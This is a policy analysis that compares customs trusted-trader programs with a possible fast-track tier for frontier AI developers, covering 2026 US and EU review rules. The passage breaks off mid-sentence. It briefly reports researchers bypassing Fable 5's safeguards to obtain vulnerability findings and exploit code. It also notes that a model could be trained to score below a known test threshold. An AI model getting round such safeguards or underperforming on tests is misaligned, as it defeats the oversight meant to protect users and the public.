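# Trusted status programs for AI developers in exchange for verified safety practices

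## What trusted status is and how customs authorities grant it

Trusted status is a regulator's formal recognition that a company meets set standards, and it earns the company faster or lighter treatment. Customs authorities have granted it to importers, carriers and other businesses that move goods across borders for more than twenty years, long enough to show what goes right and wrong. The American program is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT, or C-TPAT in older sources). The European Union and many other customs systems call their version the Authorised Economic Operator (AEO). A hypothetical vetted-developer tier would give similar treatment to companies that build the most capable AI models, once their safety practices had been checked.

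Customs authorities offer trusted status because they don't have enough inspectors to open every container. More than 11 million oceangoing containers came off ships at US seaports in fiscal year 2007, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. As an invented example, suppose inspectors at one port can open 50 of the 1,000 containers that arrive each day. If they know nothing about the senders, every container has a 5 percent chance of inspection. Now suppose half the containers belong to companies whose security the authority has already checked, and inspectors open only 1 percent of those. That uses 5 inspections and leaves 45 for the other 500 containers, which raises their chance of inspection to 9 percent.

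US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs CTPAT, relies on the same reasoning. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a later audit with the same title, reports that inspecting low-risk members less lets CBP concentrate on companies and imports that may be riskier or that it knows little about. The exchange works only if members really are safer. If the authority checks them superficially, the main effect is that smugglers learn which containers are less likely to be inspected.

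### CTPAT, from application to validation

CBP started CTPAT in November 2001 amid fears that terrorists would ship a weapon of mass destruction to an American port in a container. The program had no statutory basis until October 2006, when the Security and Accountability for Every Port Act (SAFE Port Act) wrote the existing membership process into law and added deadlines. Membership is voluntary and open to applications from importers, exporters, customs brokers, port operators, freight consolidators, manufacturers in Canada and Mexico, and carriers by air, rail, sea and road. Almost 11,000 companies belonged in August 2025.

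CBP sets minimum security criteria that cover twelve areas, from cybersecurity to container seals, and differ by type of business. Many require written procedures, such as those for issuing and controlling seals, deciding who gets an identification badge, and screening new staff and business partners. The criteria also require members with computer networks to test those networks' security regularly, and sea carriers on high-risk routes to have third parties audit their vessels' security practices at least five times a year.

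GAO described the admission process in 2008, and its outline still holds. An applicant fills in an online form, agrees to take part, and within 60 days submits a security profile, a self-assessment of its procedures against the criteria for its type of business. It also commits to working on security with its service providers, many of which operate abroad and outside CBP's jurisdiction. That commitment is a good part of what CBP gains, since it gives the agency some influence over firms it cannot regulate.

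CBP then has 90 days to compare the profile with the criteria and look for gaps. It also vets the company by reviewing its compliance with customs law and any past violations. If CBP finds nothing disqualifying, the company becomes a certified member and some benefits begin at once. Certification is therefore based on documents and background checks, before anyone from CBP has visited the company.

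Validation is the later check that the practices in the profile exist and meet the criteria. The SAFE Port Act calls for it within a year of certification. A CBP security specialist researches the company, proposes sites to visit and gives 30 days' notice. During the visit, the company explains its risk analysis and security practices, and the specialist asks about gaps. For an importer with an international supply chain, the specialist is supposed to visit foreign sites as well. CBP then gives the company a report, which can include recommended improvements, changes the company must make to meet the criteria, and a judgment on whether its benefits should continue. After that, the member updates its self-assessment every year, and CBP must revalidate the member at least every four years. The 90-day and one-year limits apply only "to the extent practicable", which gives the agency considerable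 leeway.

### What each tier earns

The SAFE Port Act sorts members into three tiers, and the benefits grow with the depth of the checking.

| Tier | What earns it | Benefits the act allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certified | Documents and background checks | A limited cut in the risk score of shipments |
| 2, validated | A validation that finds the minimum criteria met | A lower risk score, fewer cargo examinations, priority when CBP searches cargo |
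| 3, exceeding | A validation that finds practices beyond the minimum | A still lower score and fewer examinations, faster release at every threat level, a place in joint incident exercises |

Until 2005, CBP gave companies full benefits before verifying anything in their profiles. GAO objected, and CBP introduced tiers to address this. In 2008, the tiers still applied only to importers, a little under half of the members. Other members received only the benefits available at certification, because officials could not find anything more to give them. These members gained mainly by attracting business from importers, who prefer companies that accept CTPAT's requirements. CBP now assigns a tier to every type of member.

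Trusted status reduces inspections by lowering a shipment's risk score. A computer program, the Automated Targeting System, produces the score by applying rules to the data on each arriving shipment, and CBP uses it to pick out potentially high-risk cargo for more inspection. For a Tier 1 member, the act allows the score to be cut by at most 20 percent of the high-risk threshold, not of the shipment's own score, according to the statute's text on GovInfo, the US government's publication site. If the threshold were 100, the cut could be at most 20 points. A shipment that scored 115 could drop to 95, below the threshold, while one that scored 130 could drop only to 110 and would stay above it. Certification on paper can therefore bring a shipment below the threshold only if its score is close to it. GAO's summary of the act gives no figure for the further cuts at Tiers 2 and 3.

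Members also get access to Free and Secure Trade (FAST) lanes, which speed up processing at land borders, and Advance Qualified Unlading Approval (AQUA) lanes, which speed up the unloading of ships. Each member can call on a CBP specialist who knows the trade threats in its region. Members at every tier can still be inspected. As GAO notes, officers may examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary, and they run their own searches for national security or counternarcotics purposes regardless of the score. These residual checks on trusted companies catch what the vetting missed and keep a member from being sure that a given container will go through unopened.

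### The AEO program and the SAFE Framework

Officials in the European Union and elsewhere studied CTPAT early on as a possible model. In June 2005 the World Customs Organization (WCO), an international body of customs administrations, adopted the SAFE Framework of Standards to Secure and Facilitate Global Trade. (The name is unrelated to the American SAFE Port Act of 2006.) The framework sets baseline standards for how customs administrations cooperate with one another, with business, and with other government agencies. The AEO program, which the WCO introduced in 2007, is the part that concerns business. The 2025 edition of the framework requires AEOs to adopt a code of conduct and urges both customs and companies to train staff about insider threats.

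The EU's program has run since 2008 and offers two kinds of authorisation, which a company can hold together. Holders of the AEO for customs simplification (AEOC) qualify more easily for simplified customs procedures. Holders of the AEO for security and safety (AEOS) get lighter treatment in security checks and can benefit from agreements with other countries. According to the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*, applicants for either must have a clean record on customs and tax rules, no criminal offences tied to their business, proper records and sound finances. AEOC applicants must also show professional competence, and AEOS applicants must also have security measures in place.

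The EU therefore assesses more than security, and would reject an insolvent company even if its security were excellent. The EU program also has no equivalent of CTPAT's Tier 1. An applicant has to show that it meets the criteria before it receives the status.

A company applies by submitting a self-assessment questionnaire with its application. By default, the application goes to the member state where the company keeps its main customs accounts and carries out at least some of the activities in question, and all other member states then recognise the result. This prevents companies from choosing the most lenient authority, but it doesn't prevent an authority from being lenient. Once admitted, a company must tell customs without delay about anything that could affect its authorisation. The European Commission's *AEO legislation and management instruments* points to a set of worked examples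 of this duty.

In return, AEOs face fewer physical and document checks. When customs selects a shipment for a check, the company gets priority, can request a particular location, and receives advance notice for the kinds of control its authorisation covers. Giving advance notice makes sense only if customs has vetted the company well.

These rules are changing. The EU adopted a new Union Customs Code on 16 September 2026, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026) reported that the changes would come in gradually. The code keeps both AEO authorisations. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that went to the final vote, cites findings by evaluators and the EU's Court of Auditors that national practices diverged and that customs struggled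 to monitor members' compliance. Customs authorities will therefore have to monitor every AEO in depth at least once every three years, with a site visit.

The code also creates a higher status, the "Trust and Check" trader. An applicant needs at least two years of regular customs operations and must give the authorities access to three years of data. It must then give customs electronic access to its records and to data on the movement of its goods, as close to real time as technology permits. In exchange, it can release many goods without waiting for a customs officer to act and can pay duties later. Customs visits its sites at least every two years, more often than it visits those of an ordinary AEO. The EU thus gives its largest benefits to the traders it monitors most closely, reducing controls on individual shipments while increasing scrutiny of the company.

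### Mutual recognition

Two customs administrations that share a standard set of security requirements can also sign a mutual recognition arrangement, in which they agree to accept each other's validation findings. By July 2025 CBP had signed 19 of these, with partners including Canada, Mexico, Japan, India and the EU. Because the EU counts as one partner, the arrangements cover ports of entry in 45 countries, where CTPAT members can expect fewer inspections. GAO describes the arrangements as nonbinding.

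The EU's written conditions are stricter. Under the new code, it gives security and safety benefits to foreign companies only if it recognises the foreign criteria as equivalent to its own and an international agreement or EU law supports doing so. It normally expects the other country to do the same for EU companies. Mutual recognition spares a company from proving the same thing twice and makes membership more valuable. But when one country validates a company carelessly, the other also relaxes its checks on that company.

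### Applying the idea to AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its safety framework is its written rules for assessing and limiting the severe risks of those models, such as which tests a model must undergo before release and which safeguards a worrying result would trigger. A compliance audit is an outside check that the developer follows its framework, while an adequacy assessment is an outside judgment on whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

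Customs programs hardly need to distinguish compliance from adequacy, because the customs authority writes the minimum criteria and checks companies against them. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company with undemanding rules could pass a compliance audit with no findings. A regulator that granted trusted status on that basis would be rewarding the company for following its own rules. Judging whether the rules are adequate avoids this problem but requires someone to decide how much safety is enough.

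The workload would also be different. Customs officers handle millions of containers, whereas an AI regulator would oversee a small number of companies and a modest number of models, each of which takes scarce experts to review. Lighter treatment would have to be justified by the time it saves those experts or the developers, and the customs argument based on the volume of containers would not apply unchanged.

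Trusted status for developers also differs from programs in which an AI company vets outsiders, such as security researchers, and lets them use a model before the public can or with fewer restrictions. In a vetted-developer tier, the company itself would be examined in exchange for easier treatment by a government. A developer could run an excellent program for its users and still fail to qualify.

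The customs record allows four tests of such a tier. The first is whether companies join, since a voluntary program can't exchange benefits for better practices if the important firms ignore it. The second is how thoroughly authorities check members, because a warehouse visit gives stronger grounds for trust than a profile on file. The third is whether authorities suspend or remove members caught up in incidents. The fourth is whether bad actors exploit the tier. For example, a smuggler who hides drugs in a member's truck benefits from that member's low inspection rate, possibly without the member's knowledge.

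## Identifying the AI approvals that status could speed up

Trusted status is valuable to an importer because companies without it face more inspections. A vetted-developer tier would need to relieve a comparable burden, such as a mandatory government check that takes time and that officials can shorten for one company while keeping it for others. As of December 2026, frontier AI developers face many checks, but few fit that description. Most of the laws that apply to them require them to write, publish and report information, which they can do while a model is on sale. In June 2026 the US government kept two companies' leading models from the public, but it followed no published procedure, and each restriction lasted less than three weeks.

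### Voluntary testing under the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners are not vetted developers but outside organisations that get to use the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

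The government's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves before its public release. A tier that cut the 30 days to 10 would therefore not guarantee an earlier public launch.

Developers seem to care how long the waiting period is, and would probably value a shorter one. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

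The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, but its general provisions limit how much this protects developers. They leave agencies' existing legal powers untouched and give no one a right to enforce the order in court. A developer couldn't sue if testing took longer than 30 days, and the Commerce Department kept its powers over exports, which it used ten days later.

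### The directive on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticises the letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

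The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, a result in which the company had an obvious interest. But as *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the think tank Third Way, points out, the administration never explained its decision, so outsiders have no official technical account to compare with Anthropic's.

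The Commerce Department could act this quickly because of an unusual legal tool, the "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, can use one to impose a license requirement on a company at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a rule (Lawfare). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

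It is doubtful that the tool covers a case like this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rule on foreign nationals inside the country applies to the "release" of technology. Someone who asks the model a question never sees its code or its weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies might collect enough answers to train a rival model. However, export rules already exempt a close equivalent, software in a form that a skilled person could laboriously reverse engineer. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

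The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved a limited return, and Mythos 5 went back to a set of American organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were appropriate and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide regained Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

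Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, tell it sooner about ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common voluntary standard.

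In some respects the shutdown was a slow lane. It was binding and expensive, applied to one company, and ended after officials had tested that company's safeguards. But it gives developers little encouragement to join a tier. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it spend thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A vetted-developer tier would reward roughly this kind of outside testing, but that testing didn't prevent the shutdown. Sexton adds that the officials who received the Amazon report hadn't taken part in the earlier evaluations. Trusted status from one agency would have limited value if another agency could override it the same evening.

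### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

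OpenAI said publicly that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It nevertheless described its own limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

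### Whether this amounts to licensing

A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for the broad release. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official cited the June order's language against mandatory licensing.

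Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, had already argued the opposite in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In Ball's view, the order created a licensing system in practice, regardless of its wording, and the system's worst feature is that no one, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a license. Without a safety standard, officials have no basis for deciding that a powerful model is safe enough, so Ball expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had one. These delays are costly because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

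The prediction of steady refusals was wrong. Both models were available to the public within two weeks of the start of OpenAI's preview. But the government had published no standard, which supports Ball's main complaint, since no one outside the process can tell which test either model passed. The White House's account is plausible for GPT-5.6, where even OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it doesn't fit Fable 5, where the Commerce Department imposed a legal requirement. OpenAI received its request 13 days after the Fable directive, so it had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

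The disagreement matters for a vetted-developer tier because a government that denies granting permission can't very well promise some companies quicker permission. It would first have to acknowledge that it makes a decision, and then state what a developer must show and how long officials may take. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a July paper from the advocacy group ARI, also described the June actions as de facto licensing. It recommended that any restriction on a release follow a clearly defined procedure.

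### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

The framework that the June order called for could have supplied these rules. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The tests and the thresholds for covered models are classified. The White House didn't publish the framework either, although it isn't classified, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for its release, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

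There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score below a known threshold. That reason doesn't apply to how long a review takes, who decides, or which documents a company must submit. CBP publishes its minimum security criteria without disclosing which containers it will inspect. The framework may already shorten testing for developers with good safety practices, but outsiders can't tell, and a company that hasn't read it can't work toward that treatment.

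### The Joint Commitment

At the end of September, six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary four-point plan centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signers as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though later coverage lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the plan as a path toward self-regulation.

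The commitment had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

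The commitment doesn't require any release to wait, so a tier would have nothing to speed up. It could still produce evidence that a tier would need. A company that keeps its promises will have an auditor and internal standards by February, which is more than most applicants to a new program could show. But it might not have passed an audit by then. A regulator that granted lighter treatment at that stage would be rewarding companies before checking them, as CBP did until 2005.

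### State and EU duties

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, describes the main duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury. It must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

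New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed its own law in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These duties are binding, but a developer that meets them doesn't have to wait for an official to approve its model. A state could still reduce some of the paperwork for a trusted company. California already lets a large developer arrange another reasonable schedule for its quarterly summaries. This benefit is minor, but officials can adjust it for each company.

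The European Union's rules affect the timing of releases more directly. The EU AI Act's safety requirements apply to companies that train a model with at least 10^25 operations and deploy it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants them a waiver. According to Kodama and Chen, enforcement starts in August 2026. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did, or by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign, which leaves it the other means.

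Signatories must have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model, and the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. That is about four weeks, close to the American 30 days, though a developer can use the same weeks to finish other preparations. A signatory doesn't need an external evaluator if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code's definition.

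According to Commission guidelines, companies that haven't signed the EU's code may face more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. AEOs get a similar benefit, fewer document checks, but customs authorities vet them first. Signing the code is a promise to follow it, so it is closer to filing a security profile than to passing a validation.

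### Bills and proposals that could create a wait

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, with Representative Lori Trahan as a partner. The bill would have a Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and it would bring in outside audits and assessments by licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers would also have to register, but registration puts a company on a list and doesn't approve any model.

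The bill's emergency orders would be a real barrier. If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Exempting trusted developers from these orders would be a mistake, since a company with excellent practices can still build a dangerous model. Trusted status could reasonably help only with lifting an order, because officials would already know the company's safeguards and have contacts on its staff.

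Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. Most releases would therefore face no wait. Sexton wants a mandatory review of every frontier model, by CAISI or by IVOs, and argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic work and should be at least $100 million. If Congress made the review mandatory without providing the money, developers would soon be waiting for a small number of expert reviewers. A similar shortage of inspectors led customs authorities to offer trusted status, so a trusted tier for developers would be easier to justify than it is now.

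Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Legislation would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would delay the company's own research rather than its sales. Congress could easily vary the wait by company, for example by setting 90 days as the rule and 60 for vetted developers. The shorter wait may be less safe if people need the time to study the new model, because a check on the company's general practices would replace only part of that work.

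### Which checks could have a faster version

| Check | Binding? | Delays release? | Could officials shorten it for one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June order | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Yes, because 30 days is a maximum |
| Export directive | Yes | Yes, and it can withdraw a released model | Yes, but no published rule says how |
| Request to limit a launch | Not legally | 13 days for GPT-5.6 | Yes, informally |
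| Joint Commitment | No | No | It has no wait to shorten |
| State laws | Yes, New York's from January 2027 | No | Only some of the reporting |
| EU outside evaluation | For companies that sign the code | Possibly about four weeks | Some models are already exempt |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | If the bill passes | Yes, in emergencies | Only the time needed to lift an order |
| Amodei's proposed wait | If Congress enacts it | No, it delays use in building the next model | Yes |

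The June order is the most practical starting point in the United States. It sets a maximum testing period, the government already does the testing, and the agencies could shorten the period without a new law. But developers can decline to take part, and a company that wants to launch sooner could skip the testing altogether. Shorter testing would therefore attract mainly developers that already see a reason to cooperate, either to get help with security or to avoid a directive like the one on Fable 5.

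Neither the June order nor the California duties that Kodama and Chen describe offer faster review in exchange for audited safety practices. The EU's code comes closer, but its exemption from outside evaluation depends on the model, and signing the code can reduce the AI Office's requests for information before anyone has audited the company. Ball's plan rewards verified practices with legal protection or government contracts, not speed. To let a developer release a model sooner because an outsider had checked its safety practices, a rule would have to combine the EU's lighter treatment with the kind of verification that CTPAT requires for its higher tiers.

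## Choosing benefits that developers will join for

CTPAT is voluntary, and its almost 11,000 members presumably joined because they thought the benefits outweighed the burdens. AI developers would have to reach the same conclusion about a vetted-developer tier. CTPAT members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, according to program figures cited by GAO. That share measures uptake better than the number of members does, because a program could enrol thousands of small companies and still leave out most of the trade.

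Importers are the largest group of members, at 30 percent. Trucking companies that cross the Canadian border and manufacturers in Canada and Mexico each make up 18 percent. Sea carriers make up only about 1 percent or less, but a program that lost the big shipping lines would also lose a lot of cargo. Frontier AI developers are also few and important. If five of the six leading developers joined a tier, uptake would look high at 83 percent, but the sixth might be the company whose practices most needed checking.

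### Who joins and who stays out

The European Court of Auditors (2023) found the EU's AEO program sound on the whole but unevenly implemented across member states. By the Court's figures, membership grew quickly from 512 in 2008 to 11,725 in 2012 and 18,381 in 2019, then levelled off, with close to 18,000 members in 2022. AEOs took part in 74 percent of the EU's imports and 83 percent of its exports in 2020. International Tax Review's *Poland* has one of the few published counts for a single country. It places 866 of 17,290 authorisations, or 5 percent, in Poland, and the total suggests that the count dates from about 2019.

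Smaller companies are the most likely to stay out of trusted status programs. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes*, which draws on surveys, consultations and case studies from countries including Japan, Morocco and the Dominican Republic, reports that many small firms don't know about AEO status or find the guidance too complex. Others lack the money and staff to qualify and keep complying. Some doubt that the benefits justify the cost, and customs offices often can't give them the help they need. HMRC, Britain's tax and customs authority, commissioned telephone interviews with 500 businesses in June 2018, 448 of them small or medium-sized. Few of the smaller firms knew much about any of the simplified customs procedures available to them.

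A frontier AI developer has lawyers and lobbyists, so it would certainly hear about a new tier. It is more likely to doubt that the status is worth having, as large traders and their associations do with authorised economic operator (AEO) status in customs. BusinessEurope (2021) and other business associations urged the European Commission to offer AEOs "real and innovative simplifications". One of their priorities was self-assessment, in which a trusted company carries out some customs formalities itself. The EU's new "Trust and Check" status partly provides for this. The European Business Council in Japan reports in *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO)* that the Japanese status hasn't eased the administrative burden as companies expected, and that in many cases the burden has grown.

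### Promised benefits and delivered ones

Part of the dissatisfaction arises because many AEOs don't receive benefits that EU law entitles them to. In September and October 2022, the European Court of Auditors surveyed AEOs in every member state and received 3,259 replies out of about 18,000 possible. Only 60 percent of respondents had noticed fewer physical and document checks as a result of their status, 49 percent had received advance notice when customs selected a shipment for a check, and 35 percent had received priority treatment.

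The low figures have some innocent explanations. A company that customs never selects can't receive advance notice of a check, and respondents could answer that a question didn't apply to them. The response rate was also under 20 percent, partly because some customs authorities advertised the survey on their websites, although the auditors had asked them to email it to their AEOs. The European Commission's reply to the audit, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), adds that the law lets customs withhold notice when a warning could jeopardise the check. But the Commission, which had sent its own teams to every member state between 2019 and 2022, conceded that in some of them it was unclear whether companies were getting the benefits the law entitled them to.

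The auditors also visited Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, and found that the benefits differed widely. One country halved its checks on AEOs overall, while another considered AEO status only selectively when choosing whom to check. Three gave advance notice of checks only in some cases. Some countries made the benefits depend on a company's role in the shipment. One gave them only if an AEO had filed the customs declaration or was receiving the goods, so a trucking company could pass the same vetting and gain very little.

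U.S. Customs and Border Protection advertised lower inspection rates to members of its trusted-trader program for about five years without sound evidence that members consistently received them. From 2012 it used a reporting tool called the Dashboard to compile inspection rates, holds and processing times for members and nonmembers. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the Dashboard's data were too unreliable to measure the benefits.

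The repair took two more years. CBP had trouble moving data from an older system, and then found members whose accounts showed the wrong status. A government shutdown delayed the corrections, and GAO closed its recommendation in March 2019, after CBP showed that it had fixed those accounts. CBP needed correct accounts to measure the benefits, but correcting them didn't prove that members' containers were being inspected less often.

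Members nonetheless seem fairly content. Industry officials who met GAO's auditors during the 2017 review generally praised CTPAT. In its reply, the European Commission cited a forthcoming study in which a large majority of AEOs thought the benefits outweighed the costs. Both groups consist largely of companies that joined and stayed, so we can learn little from their opinions about what deterred others. Members may also value the status for reasons unrelated to inspections. In the World Customs Journal, Schramm lists a clearer view of the supply chain and recognition as a secure business among the advantages of AEO status.

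A designer can avoid some of this trouble by choosing benefits that companies can verify for themselves. A lower inspection rate is hard to verify. Suppose customs normally inspects 5 percent of shipments and promises an importer half that rate. If the importer sends 200 shipments a year, it should expect 5 inspections instead of 10. If it gets 7, it can't tell whether customs kept the promise, because either rate could easily produce that number. A deadline is much easier to verify, because a developer promised an answer within 10 days will know by the eleventh day whether it got one.

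### What a shorter review is worth

Developers now release models so often that even short waits add up. A tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023.

A developer that releases a model every 49 days releases about 7.4 a year. Holding each finished model for a 30-day government review would add up to about 220 days of waiting a year. Shortening the reviews to 10 days would reduce the total to about 75 days, saving nearly 150. At the 2023 pace of releases, the same change would have saved only about 43 days a year, so the benefit has more than tripled as releases have become more frequent.

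The developer can keep selling its previous model during the 220 days of review, and its researchers can work on the next one. New models would still appear every 49 days, each 30 days later than it could have. With each release, the developer loses a month in which its newest model might have been ahead of competitors' models. If every competitor faces the same wait, much of that loss disappears, although rivals in countries without a review would still gain. The cut to 10 days is therefore most valuable to a developer when its competitors don't get it.

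The figure of 220 days is also close to a maximum. Many releases might not be powerful enough to need a review, and the 30 days of access under the June order are voluntary and a ceiling. More importantly, giving the government early access need not delay a release at all. Officials can test a model while the developer runs its own safety tests, fixes faults and writes documentation. The review adds a delay only if it lasts longer than this remaining work:

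*added delay = length of review − remaining preparation time (or zero, if preparation takes longer)*

| Preparation the developer still has to do | Delay from a 30-day review | Delay from a 10-day review | Days saved per year by the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 10 days | About 150 |
| 20 days | 10 days | None | About 75 |
| 30 days or more | None | None | None |

The shorter review is most useful to developers that do no further testing, and it doesn't help a developer that spends a month testing each model before release. If speed were the tier's only benefit, it would therefore appeal most to the companies there is least reason to trust. Vetting could screen out careless applicants, but careful developers would still need a reason to apply.

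An early answer from officials might give developers a reason to join. Suppose officials test the model for 10 days and then tell the developer about any objections. A careful developer with 20 days of preparation left can use that time to strengthen its safeguards, instead of learning of a problem just before the launch. It would also be less likely to face an objection after the launch, like the one Anthropic faced in June. An early answer is useful only if officials stand by it, so the agencies would have to agree beforehand on what kind of new evidence could reopen the decision.

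### Fewer repeat reviews

A regulator could also skip some reviews. If a trusted developer needed a full 30-day review for only every second release, its waits would fall from about 220 days a year to about 110. A 15-day review of every release would save the developer as much time, but it might not reduce the experts' work, since officials might shorten the review just by putting more staff on it at once. Skipping reviews would spare experts any work on half of the releases.

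*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a reason to attach status to the company instead of examining each model from scratch. Developers make small changes to their models almost every week, and future models may keep learning after release, so it is hard to say when one model ends and another begins. Ball would regulate the company, including its research practices, internal processes and all its models, even those it uses only internally. Customs authorities assess traders in a similar way.

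But an assessment of the company can't show that a particular update has made a model much better at cyberattacks. A program could give every new version a short standard test, and excuse a trusted developer from the full review only if the version showed no large gain in dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice already exempts some models from outside evaluation on a similar basis. Under either approach, the developer would still face a full review of its most capable models, which are probably the ones it most wants to release quickly.

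### Protection from lawsuits

Ball's paper offers developers legal protection in place of faster review. The protection is from tort liability, the duty to compensate people whom one has wrongfully harmed. If a criminal used an AI model to defraud someone, for instance, the victim might sue the model's developer for failing to prevent it. Under Ball's proposal, a developer with verified safety practices would have a safe harbor from such lawsuits. The scheme works in seven steps:

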